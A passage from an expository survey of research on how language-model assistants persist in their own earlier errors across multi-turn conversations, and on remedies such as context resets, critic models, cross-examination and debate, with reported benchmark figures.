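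In the snowball example, the specification would contain the target, the rate and the melting. The audit would find that "three hours" ignores the melting. With Augment, the assistant would read this criticism along with its old answer. With Reset, it would read only the complete problem and any calculation that was still valid.

A third version, Rewrite, lets a model write the new context freely. The default, Gated Reset, leaves the first one or two user messages alone and allows at most three resets per conversation. AC3 needs two or three extra model calls each time it analyses a conversation.

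### Results on split tasks

The first tests used tasks that GPT-5-mini had usually failed when the user revealed them piece by piece. All the methods started from the same failed conversations and regenerated only the last reply.

| Right answers, selected tasks | Mathematics | Code | Database queries | Function calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 60.0% | 15.8% | 4.0% | 34.8% |
| Assistant omission | 85.0% | 73.7% | 32.0% | 82.6% |
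| ERGO | 80.0% | 43.9% | 12.0% | 43.5–52.2% |
| AC3, Augment | 80.0% | 52.6% | 32.0% | 47.8% |
| AC3, Gated Reset | 80.0% | 64.4% | 38.7% | 61.3% |

Each column covers only 19 to 25 tasks, and all figures except Gated Reset's and ERGO's code score come from single runs. The samples are too small to rank ERGO and AC3 reliably. Omission does well partly because the user's messages in this test contain the whole task.

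The selection also exaggerates the gains, because a model that fails a task several times partly through bad luck will tend to do better on the next attempt with any method. The results on complete sets of tasks are therefore more informative. With GPT-5.4-mini as the assistant, Reset raised accuracy on 107 database tasks from 56.1% to 75.7%, compared with 69.2% for omission. On 100 programming tasks, Reset raised accuracy from 83.0% to 92.0%.

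The same model solved 94.4% of the database tasks when it received each one in a single message. When the tasks were spread over several messages, it scored about 25 points lower even with none of its earlier replies in context, so those replies caused only part of the loss. The researchers found that the simulated user sometimes distorted a requirement while rewording it, and no method that works from the user's messages can recover information lost this way.

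In mathematics, Reset may have helped mainly because the analyzer solved the problem. In a larger test with three other models, the analyzer's output already contained the answer in 47% of cases, and Reset did no better than the full conversation in the rest. The output rarely contained the answer in code and database queries, where the gains remained large when those cases were excluded.

Reset and Augment use the same analysis, so comparing them shows the effect of keeping the old conversation in the context. The two versions of Reset beat Augment by 5 to 12 points on code and by 7 to 16 on database queries. Apparently, a correct specification and a list of errors don't fully cancel the influence of the earlier answer. On mathematics, Augment did as well as Gated Reset.

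### Results in other conversations

AC3 did not improve tool use. The table gives the share of tau2-bench tasks solved over three runs of 19 tasks.

| | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 68.4% | 70.2% | 78.9% |
| Assistant omission | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AC3, Gated Reset | 57.9% | 57.9% | 71.9% |

Gated Reset avoided the collapse because the analyzer recorded the tool results it had received. It still scored 7 to 12 points lower than keeping the full conversation, although with so few tasks, differences of that size could be due to chance. Gated Reset may also have had little to correct. When one researcher read 11 failures by GPT-5-mini, only one appeared to result from context pollution. A bug also inserted raw analyzer output into the agent's briefing in about half of the calls, but fixing it in one condition raised the score by only 2.3 points.

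In real WildChat conversations, GPT-5-mini preferred AC3's replies over those based on the full history in 72% to 84% of the published comparisons. This evidence is weak because the result depends on which model is the judge. On one set of 51 replies, GPT-5-mini preferred Reset over omission, while three other models preferred omission.

AC3 is also better suited to correcting misread requests than false statements about the world. Its audit compares the assistant's work with the user's requirements. If the assistant gives a wrong date for a treaty and the user never mentioned a date, nothing in the specification contradicts the wrong date. The analyzer could list it as correct work, and Reset would carry it into the new context. If Reset drops the date instead, the assistant only returns to its clean baseline.

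### Why the analyzer must not see the assistant's messages

The assistant's replies can mislead the analyzer even though it is a fresh instance explicitly told to look for mistakes. The researchers tested this by using Augment on the same selected tasks and letting the analyzer read the whole conversation while it wrote the specification.

| What the analyzer sees | Mathematics | Code | Database queries |
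|---|---|---|---|
| Only the user's side while writing the specification | 80% | 53% | 32% |
| Both sides while writing the specification | 40% | 11% | 8% |
| Both sides, with specification and audit in one step | 55% | 21% | 4% |
| No analysis | 60% | 16% | 4% |

In mathematics, showing the analyzer the assistant's messages lowered accuracy from 80% to 40%, below the 60% that the model reached with no analysis. Each figure comes from a single run on about 20 problems, so the drop is from 16 correct answers to 8. Results for code and database queries also fell sharply.

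A likely explanation is that the analyzer copied the assistant's assumptions into the specification. If the assistant had ignored the melting snow, the specification might omit it too, and the audit would then accept the answer of three hours. This would also explain why the one-step version did better than the two-step version on mathematics and code, since it didn't take a faulty specification as given.

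Telling the analyzer to consider only the user's requirements did not solve the problem, so the researchers had to remove the assistant's messages from its input. Following the advice to ask the model for a consolidated version of the conversation carries the same risk, because all the model's old replies are still in its input. It is safer to copy only the user's messages into a new conversation and ask for the consolidation there.

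### Summaries that preserve the error

The Pokémon agent's summaries carried false information forward. Even a faithful summary can do this, because it includes the assistant's wrong conclusions.

The AC3 researchers tested this by having a model condense the history after each turn, with instructions to preserve the content and not look for errors. On the 107 database tasks, accuracy was 53.3% with one call per turn and 47.7% with two, compared with 56.1% for the full conversation and 75.7% for Reset. The two-call version used slightly more model calls than Reset, so a lack of computation doesn't explain its lower accuracy. The model didn't point out an error by the assistant in any of the 340 summaries the researchers checked.

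Huang and colleagues found that summaries often worked as well as the full history or better. This is compatible with the database result. Their summaries reduced each reply to one sentence, leaving little room for faulty reasoning, and many of the real messages didn't depend on earlier replies. On the database tasks, a single wrong assumption could make the final query wrong. The studies also used different measures, and a judge may prefer a shorter, more focused reply even if it contains the same error.

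The AC3 researchers also rebuilt a published method that condenses the history in the background. It acted too late to change more than 6 of the 107 database conversations, and when they made it act earlier, accuracy fell to 47.7%.

### What a reset throws away

Reset is effective at removing false claims because it removes almost everything the assistant wrote. In one test, the researchers planted a false statement and a true one in the assistant's messages. Reset removed the false statement in 123 of 126 conversations, but it also removed most of the true ones.

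In a second test, the researchers took 111 passages that the assistant had written across 30 conversations, deleted them one at a time and regenerated the final reply many times. Most deletions made little difference, and the average gain in accuracy was 2 points. Deleting sixteen of the passages raised or lowered accuracy by at least 25 points, compared with about nine expected by chance. Harmful content therefore seems to be concentrated in a few passages.

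Reset removed all seven harmful passages that the researchers could trace, but it didn't single them out. It kept only 5 of the 66 traceable passages overall and none of the useful ones. Rewrite kept no traceable passages. The improvement must therefore come mainly from rebuilding the user's request, not from separating the assistant's good work from its mistakes. Relying on the rebuilt request is safe when the user's messages define the whole task. Otherwise, the next instance depends on the analyzer's list of correct work for anything that only the assistant had written.

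### Replacing one reply at a time

If only a few passages do harm, editing just those should preserve more of the conversation. Li and colleagues tested this with a procedure they call Turn Surgery. They replaced one of the assistant's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", left everything before it unchanged and replayed the user's later messages. The model wrote a new reply to each of those messages, and the researchers scored the last one. They repeated this for each of the other replies.

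They applied it to 237 conversations in which a model had done worse with the split task than with the complete one. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the result. In 48.4% of the 157 conversations scored as right or wrong, at least one replacement turned the wrong answer into a right one. On average, 31.5% of the replacements in a conversation improved the result, 57.6% changed nothing and 10.8% made the result worse.

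The share of harmful replacements is misleadingly low because two thirds of the conversations already had the lowest possible score and could not get worse. All the harm occurred in the 80 conversations about table captions and summaries. Judging from the overall share, about a third of the replacements there lowered the score.

Some of the successes were probably also due to chance, because a conversation counted as a success if replacing any one of its roughly six replies worked. When the researchers ran 60 of the replacements with the largest effects two more times, 17 did not have an effect in the same direction in all three runs.

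Turn Surgery identifies a harmful reply only after someone has tried the alternatives and scored them against the right answer, which a user who needed the procedure wouldn't have. Li and colleagues therefore looked for signs that might reveal the harmful reply in advance. Its distance from the end of the conversation didn't help, and earlier replies were only slightly more likely to be harmful than later ones. In Qwen3-14B, the attention a reply received, meaning its weight in the model's calculations, didn't distinguish harmful replies from irrelevant ones either. Two thirds of the conversations with a helpful replacement had more than one, so there was often no single mistake to find.

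Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ACR*, trained a controller to choose among several such edits during a conversation. One edit uses a separate verifier to check each statement in the history and rewrites the false ones in place. Another cuts the history back to the point before the reasoning went wrong. The controller can also shorten the history, filter it, add a reminder or leave it unchanged. It learns from examples in which a model failed with the original history and succeeded with the edited one.

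Rewriting a false statement in place, unlike deleting it, keeps the conversation coherent and lets later messages refer to the corrected version. But the verifier will miss errors it shares with the model, and it may replace a true statement with a false one. Cutting the history back requires locating the error, but not finding a correct replacement.

### Finding the misunderstanding without knowing the answer

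*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents Loci, a method that estimates where a conversation went wrong. Loci needs a list of everything the user might want and a signal that the assistant's proposal was wrong. Suppose a user looking for a flight writes "Not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records that the flight must leave before 6 p.m. If the user later rejects the flight the assistant proposes, the rejection shows that something is wrong but not which recorded requirement caused the problem.

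Loci considers each remaining flight in turn and asks which requirements would have to be wrong if that were the flight the user wanted. It gives more weight to flights that would require fewer mistakes. The score of requirement i is

cᵢ = sum of b(x) over all flights x that requirement i excludes

where b(x) is the estimated probability that the user wants flight x. In the simplest case, b(x) is proportional to a product with one factor for each requirement. The factor is ρ if the flight meets the requirement and 1 − ρ if it doesn't, where ρ is the assumed probability that the assistant recorded a requirement correctly.

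Suppose the assistant has recorded that the flight must be direct, leave before 6 p.m. and cost less than $300. After the rejection, four flights remain, and ρ is 0.9.

| Remaining flight | Requirements it violates | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | Time | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| B | Time | 0.081 |
| C | Price | 0.081 |
| D | Price and direct flight | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 |

The weights add up to 0.252. The time requirement excludes A and B, so its score is 0.162/0.252, or 64%. The price requirement scores 36% and the direct-flight requirement 4%. The scores can add up to more than 100% because several requirements may be wrong at once.

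The assistant then acts on the highest score. It deletes the requirement if the score is high enough, asks the user to confirm the requirement if the score is moderate, and keeps everything and continues if the score is low. In the example, it would probably ask about the departure time.

In a test of Loci based on MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about hotels, restaurants and travel, the researchers planted errors in the recorded requirements. The requirement Loci chose first was indeed wrong in 75.8% of failed conversations, compared with 52.8% for a requirement chosen at random. Random choice does this well because the conversations contain few requirements and sometimes more than one error.

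They also counted how many more exchanges the assistant needed to reach the right answer. The first column below is for a guessing game in which Llama 3.1 8B asked its own questions and made its own mistakes.

| Method after a rejected proposal | Guessing game | MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|
| Start again | 41.8 | 3.17 |
| Check requirements with the user, latest first | 20.2 | 3.54 |
| Loci | 8.1 | 2.63 |

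Restarting took a lot of work in the guessing game because the assistant lost many useful answers and could make new mistakes while collecting them again. In MultiWOZ, the assistant could recover a lost requirement with one direct question, so restarting took little more work than Loci and less than checking the requirements in order. Precise repair is worthwhile mainly when the earlier conversation would be hard to replace.

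Morosini and colleagues also asked Llama to identify its own mistakes in the guessing game. The assistant needed 41.1% fewer exchanges when it checked requirements in the order Loci suggested than when it followed Llama's order. Llama may have misjudged its earlier interpretations for the same reason it made them.

Loci's task is easier than finding a false factual claim. It works only if its list contains what the user wants and the user doesn't change their mind. The user also recognises a wrong proposal immediately and answers questions about it reliably. Someone who asks when a treaty was signed usually can't tell that the date they are given is wrong, so they may never send the rejection that starts the search.

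## Giving the answer to another instance or another model to criticize

If the user can't tell that an answer is wrong, another instance of the model or a different model can criticize it. The critic didn't write the answer, so it has no earlier text of its own to justify. But it may make the same mistake or object to claims that are right.

### What to give the critic

Anyone who sets up such a review has to make several choices:

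- The critic can be a new instance of the same model or a model from another developer.
- It can read the answer alone, the answer with the user's request, or the whole conversation. The whole conversation can mislead it, as the assistant's messages misled the AC3 analyzer. But a critic that reads the answer alone can't notice a misread question, such as the one about the capital of Georgia.
- The prompt can reveal or hide who wrote the answer.
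- There can be one critic or several, and several critics may or may not read one another's comments.
- The original instance, the critic, a fresh instance or a person can make the final revision.

Most experiments change more than one of these at a time, which makes it hard to tell which choice produced the result.

### Reviewing the answer in a new session

The simplest version is to copy the finished text into a new session and ask for a review. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared this with reviews in the original session. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. For example, one function counted Saturdays as business days, and one script credited the wrong company with creating a technical standard.

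A program compared each reviewer's findings with the list of planted errors. Precision is the share of findings that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer found. F1 combines the two, so a reviewer can't score well by reporting everything or almost nothing:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Song calculated all three for each review and then averaged them, so the F1 values below don't follow exactly from the other two columns.

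| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Original session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, text and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The first version of the paper claimed that the text-only review in a new session beat all the others. That claim came from the first of three runs, in which the text-only review scored 37.2% and a single review in the original session scored 25.7%. In the second run, the text-only review scored 25.0% and the single review scored 28.6%.

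Song later found that the script that wrote the result files for the third run of single reviews in the original session already contained 92% of the descriptions of findings word for word. Nobody can therefore confirm that they came from the model, and the corrected version leaves this run out. The remaining difference of 1.5 points between a new session and a single self-review could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). With the run included, the difference between the two would have counted as significant.

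Only the advantage over a second review in the original session remained after the correction, and it has other possible explanations. Song's script for the second review included an instruction to concentrate on parts the model hadn't mentioned. If the score covers only the second list of findings, this instruction would have lowered it by steering the model away from errors it had already reported. But many of the new-session reviews were in English, while the program matched words against Korean descriptions, which may have put the new sessions at a disadvantage.

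Claude planted the errors in separate sessions, so even the reviewer in the original session had not reasoned its way into them. The experiment therefore tests how well a model reviews a text with and without its history, but is only indirect evidence about a model's commitment to its own mistakes.

Song also used the method on the paper itself. One new session found 15 errors, including numbers that differed between the abstract and the tables. Another then found wrong or invented author names that the first had missed in 7 of the 15 references. Neither noticed that two percentages the paper attributed to Tsui's work on the blind spot don't appear there. Song discovered this only by checking every citation against its source. A new session can find contradictions within a text, but detecting a false statement that fits the rest of the text may require an outside document.

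### Adding a reviewer from another developer

In *When Does a Second Model Help*, Song (2026) then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash review the same 30 pieces. GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of about 32%, but this was not significantly different from Claude's 28.6% in a new session. The two Gemini models scored between 24.0% and 29.0%, so a different model isn't automatically a better critic.

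Pairs of reviews showed a larger difference. The reviewers in this table saw only the text.

| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Both by Claude in new sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One by Claude, one by GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| Both by GPT-5.4, on 29 of the pieces | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| One by each, on the same 29 pieces | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

Pairing Claude with GPT-5.4 found significantly more errors than using Claude twice, but not significantly more than using GPT-5.4 twice. Most of the 14-point gain over two Claude reviews may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer of these texts, rather than from combining the models. The 56.7% for the mixed pair is also its best result. Across the available combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and two Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%.

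The two models tended to miss the same errors. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Claude also found. If their misses had been independent, together they would have found about 96 errors instead of 85. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only to 87.

Song also measured the overlap between pairs of reviews by dividing the number of errors both found by the number at least one found. Overlap was 60% between the original Claude session and a new one. It averaged 52% between two new Claude sessions, 46% between Claude and GPT-5.4, and 37% between Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Starting a new session therefore hardly changed which errors Claude found, while switching to another model changed more of them. Overlap also depends on how many errors each reviewer finds, so these figures don't prove that the models have different weaknesses.

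The gain may not extend to errors that models make themselves. Song repeated the comparison with published reviews of answers by GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B, many of which contained real mistakes. Replacing one of two self-reviews with a review by Claude 3 Opus changed recall by 0.5 points, indistinguishable from no change. Those models are much older, and the reviewers judged each answer as a whole, so this test doesn't contradict the other result.

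Both of Song's papers are single-author preprints without peer review, and nobody can fully verify their records. The only records of Claude's reviews are summaries that another Claude session transcribed. GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was, although none of GPT-5.4's findings mentions the answer files. Nobody checked the matching program by hand, and it could credit a finding that pointed at the right line but described a different problem.

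The experiments also didn't include revising the texts after the findings were listed, so the results measure detection but not how often revision would fix errors or make the texts worse.

### Cross-examining the author

A critic can also put questions to the model that made the claim. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, based such a procedure on the cross-examination of witnesses in court:

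1. One model, the examiner, reads the claim and writes questions about it.
2. The model that made the claim, the examinee, answers them.
3. The examiner can ask follow-up questions, within a limit of five turns.
4. The examiner decides whether the claim is correct. If it gives no clear verdict, the program counts the claim as rejected.

In the paper's example, the examinee claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, the examinee answers Hymenaeus. The examiner rejects the claim because it contradicts this answer.

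The examinee can still see its original claim and may simply repeat it, unlike in claim-by-claim checks run in fresh contexts. The method still found most errors. In the main test, ChatGPT was both examiner and examinee on 1,000 questions from each of four sets. The table compares a majority vote over three examinations with asking "Are you sure?" once. The last column is calculated from the published precision, recall and initial accuracy.

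| Question set | Claims right at the start | Errors caught by "Are you sure?" | Errors caught by cross-examination | Right claims rejected by cross-examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 80.9% | 25.2% | 75.8% | about 3% |
| TriviaQA | 77.2% | 17.9% | 80.8% | about 4% |
| Natural Questions | 53.3% | 29.1% | 76.1% | about 14% |
| PopQA | 45.6% | 35.7% | 84.0% | about 15% |

Cross-examination caught at least twice as many errors in every set, but it took much more computation, since each examination used about seven questions and the vote needed three examinations. It also gives a verdict without a corrected answer, so discarding every rejected claim removes most of the false ones but leaves nothing in their place.

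Cohen and colleagues attribute much of the success to the follow-up questions. However, they seem to compare a vote over three examinations with follow-ups to a single examination without them. For GPT-3, the F1 of a single examination was only 0.2 to 3.9 points higher with follow-ups than without.

The examiner also caught deliberately invented errors more often than real ones. When Cohen and colleagues had ChatGPT make up false answers, such as placing the town of Fontenay in Antarctica, three-way votes rejected 87% to 99% of them.

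To find out why the examiner missed some real errors, the researchers read 96 examinations. In about 80% of those where the examiner had accepted a false claim, the examinee had also answered at least one question wrongly. For instance, it claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six) and gave the same number when questioned. Questioning can expose a false claim only if some of the model's other answers conflict with it. Because the examinee could see its claim, the transcript doesn't show whether it repeated the number to stay consistent or because it didn't have the correct one.

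### Debate and majority voting

In a debate, several instances answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. After one or more rounds, a program usually takes the most common answer. Huang and colleagues found that a vote among independent answers did better than debate on school mathematics. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) made the same comparison on seven test sets with five instances of a model.

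| Method | Model outputs per question | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 5 | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 15 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 30 | 70.5% | 67.6% |

For Qwen, the difference comes almost entirely from simple arithmetic, where voting reached 99% and two rounds of debate reached 76%. On the other six sets, Qwen averaged 73.2% with voting and 73.4% with debate, while Llama still did about 2.5 points better with voting. Debate therefore used three times as many outputs and did about as well or worse.

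Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model. Each agent gives every possible answer a weight, and its probability of choosing an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After reading other answers, it adds one to the weight of an answer each time that answer appears. Suppose an agent has a total weight of A and reads n answers, and that all the agents, including this one, have the same probability p of being right. Its expected probability of being right in the next round is

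(A × p + n × p) / (A + n) = p

For example, an agent with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one is right 60% of the time. If it reads five answers from agents like itself, on average three will be right and two wrong. The weights then become 9 and 6, so the agent is still right 60% of the time. A process like this, whose expected next value equals its current value, is called a martingale. An individual agent may move towards the truth or away from it, but the debate doesn't change the average chance of a right answer.

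In the model, agents count answers without judging the arguments for them. This leaves out the main reason to hold a debate, so the model can't prove that arguments are useless. But in the experiments, the average accuracy of the individual agents stayed roughly flat over the rounds, as the model predicts.

Voting, by contrast, amplifies whichever answer is most common. If each instance has a 40% chance of giving the right answer and a 30% chance of giving each of two wrong ones, a large enough vote will almost always be right. But if a wrong answer is the most likely one, a larger vote is more likely to be wrong.

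The researchers also tried to stop agents from abandoning right answers. When each agent kept any answer that matched the previous majority, Qwen's average after two rounds rose to 76.3%, still slightly below plain voting. Debate did far better than voting only when the program used the answer key to prevent agents from changing right answers, which isn't possible in practice. Giving the agents different professional roles helped a little on medical questions, where debate reached up to 84.2%, compared with 82.4% for voting.

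Agents may also respond to who gave an answer. In the transcripts published with *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025), by the same researchers, some agents reached the right conclusion but then deferred to another agent, and others adopted another agent's opinion without examining it. When the prompts no longer showed who had said what, the agents paid more attention to the arguments. The paper also measures the gap between a model's tendency to conform and its tendency to stick to its own answer. In a result Song cites, hiding identities reduced this gap from 0.608 to 0.024 for one model on MMLU exam questions. Hiding identities removes a bias but gives the agents no new information, so it doesn't necessarily make their answers more accurate.

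### Why critics miss errors and raise false alarms

A critic model can't recognise a false claim if it would make the same error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined shared errors across more than 350 models. In one of its datasets, Song reports, two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among three wrong options would have produced agreement a third of the time. Some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, which may explain part of the agreement. Errors were more correlated between models with the same developer or base architecture, and also between more accurate models. A strong critic from another company may therefore share more errors than expected with the strong model whose answer it checks.

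A critic's agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the critic tends to make the same errors as the author. Suppose that author and critic each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, about 0.4% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If instead the critic is wrong on half of the questions the author gets wrong, and they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, the figure rises to about 3.4%. That is more than eight times as high, although both models are still 90% accurate.

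Models may also rate their own text too highly. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models favor their own output over comparable text from other sources. This preference remains even when a new session removes the conversation, because the critic has the same weights as the model that wrote the answer.

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, looked for a similar effect in reasoning about audio recordings. Six models wrote step-by-step answers, and the same models then judged which steps were wrong. Four of them, including the two strongest open critics in the test, judged their own reasoning less accurately than the other models' reasoning, while the remaining two judged their own more accurately. This is only weak evidence that models are worse at finding their own errors, because a strong model's errors may be harder for any critic to find. A better test would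 compare how well different critics judge the same text.

The benchmark also shows that a model can answer questions well and still be a poor critic. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered relatively well but was weak at criticism, while two smaller Gemma models were better at finding errors than at answering. A developer should therefore choose a critic by testing how well it finds errors.

False alarms are common too. In Song's experiment with outside models, about 70% of GPT-5.4's findings matched no planted error. Some of these probably described real defects that Claude had introduced by accident, but nobody checked how many. An automatic classification did attribute 187 of the outside models' 1,995 unmatched findings to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that some feature or tool related to Claude didn't exist, a mistake that a reviewer can easily make when its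 training data predates the feature or tool.

The critic's severity ratings help only a little in sorting the findings. The outside models rated 70.0% of the findings that matched a planted error as major or critical, but also 54.7% of those that didn't.

### Returning the criticism to the author

The model that wrote the answer is the obvious choice to act on the criticism. It can err by ignoring a justified objection or by accepting a mistaken one. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured both tendencies in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*.

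Researchers asked Gemma 3 12B for the latitude of a city and gave it two options. A second prompt either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". The prompt also described advice from another language model and stated that model's accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The researchers had invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. Gemma then chose again.

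| Advice | Changed answer when it was shown | Changed answer when it was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | about 12% |
| Same answer | 0% | almost 0% |
| Opposite answer | 39.2% | 85.0% |

The 12%, calculated from the published averages, is how often the model chose differently without any new information. When the model could see its first answer, it never changed that answer without opposing advice, and it resisted such advice much more often. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by an average of 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new evidence.

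This is direct evidence of commitment, and further tests ruled out some simple explanations. When the researchers asked which of two numbers is even and put the wrong answer in the model's turn, the model usually corrected it, so it wasn't just copying. The effect was also about as strong when the prompt listed the latitudes of invented cities, so it didn't depend on recalling facts from training.

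The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden. Tsui's experiment couldn't separate the effect of the speaker from that of the position in the conversation, but this result suggests that a statement about who wrote an answer can by itself affect whether a model changes it.

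Hiding the answer, however, made the model far too easy to persuade. If the model's confidence in its answer is p and the adviser's accuracy is q, its confidence after opposing advice should be

p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q)

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.7, the probability that the model's answer is right is 0.24/0.38, or about 63%, so the model should keep it. In general, the model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma kept its choice only if its confidence was much higher than the adviser's accuracy.

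| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence above which the model should keep its answer | Confidence above which Gemma usually did |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question is only guessing, but Gemma usually followed the advice unless Gemma was more than 77% confident in its own answer. On average, opposing advice lowered Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice changed it by almost the right amount.

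When the first answer was visible and the advice opposed it, the two biases partly cancelled out, and the model's final confidence was only about 9 points too high. When the answer was hidden, its confidence was 30 points too low. Removing the first answer or attributing it to someone else may therefore stop the model from favoring its old claim but leave it too willing to accept the critic's.

Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see. The researchers could measure confidence for two of the three, and both overreacted to opposing advice as well. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model didn't follow the advice properly. The answers were single letters without reasoning, and the advice contained no arguments, so newer models that receive a detailed critique may weigh it differently.

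A model's willingness to accept criticism isn't enough to make its answers more accurate. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 two-option questions correctly, and a critic objects to 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. That gives 80 justified objections and 90 mistaken ones. If the model accepts 39% of both kinds, it corrects about 31 wrong answers and abandons about 35 right ones. If it accepts 85%, it corrects 68 and abandons about 77. Accepting more objections increases the net loss because the model accepts both kinds at the same rate and more of them are mistaken.

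Revision helps only if the model that wrote the answer accepts justified objections more often than mistaken ones. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, the model was more likely to change answers it had been unsure about, which gives some protection against mistaken objections. But confident false claims get the same protection as confident true ones, and they are the most important kind to correct when a model tends to stick to its earlier answers.

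It is safer to have a fresh instance judge each objection before anyone changes the text. This instance should receive the disputed passage, the user's request and the evidence for the objection. If the evidence is inconclusive, the passage should stay as it is. A critic that only states its disagreement leaves the judging instance to decide which side to trust, whereas anyone can check a calculation, such as the one that refutes GPT-4's factorisation of 9677, whichever model wrote the answer.
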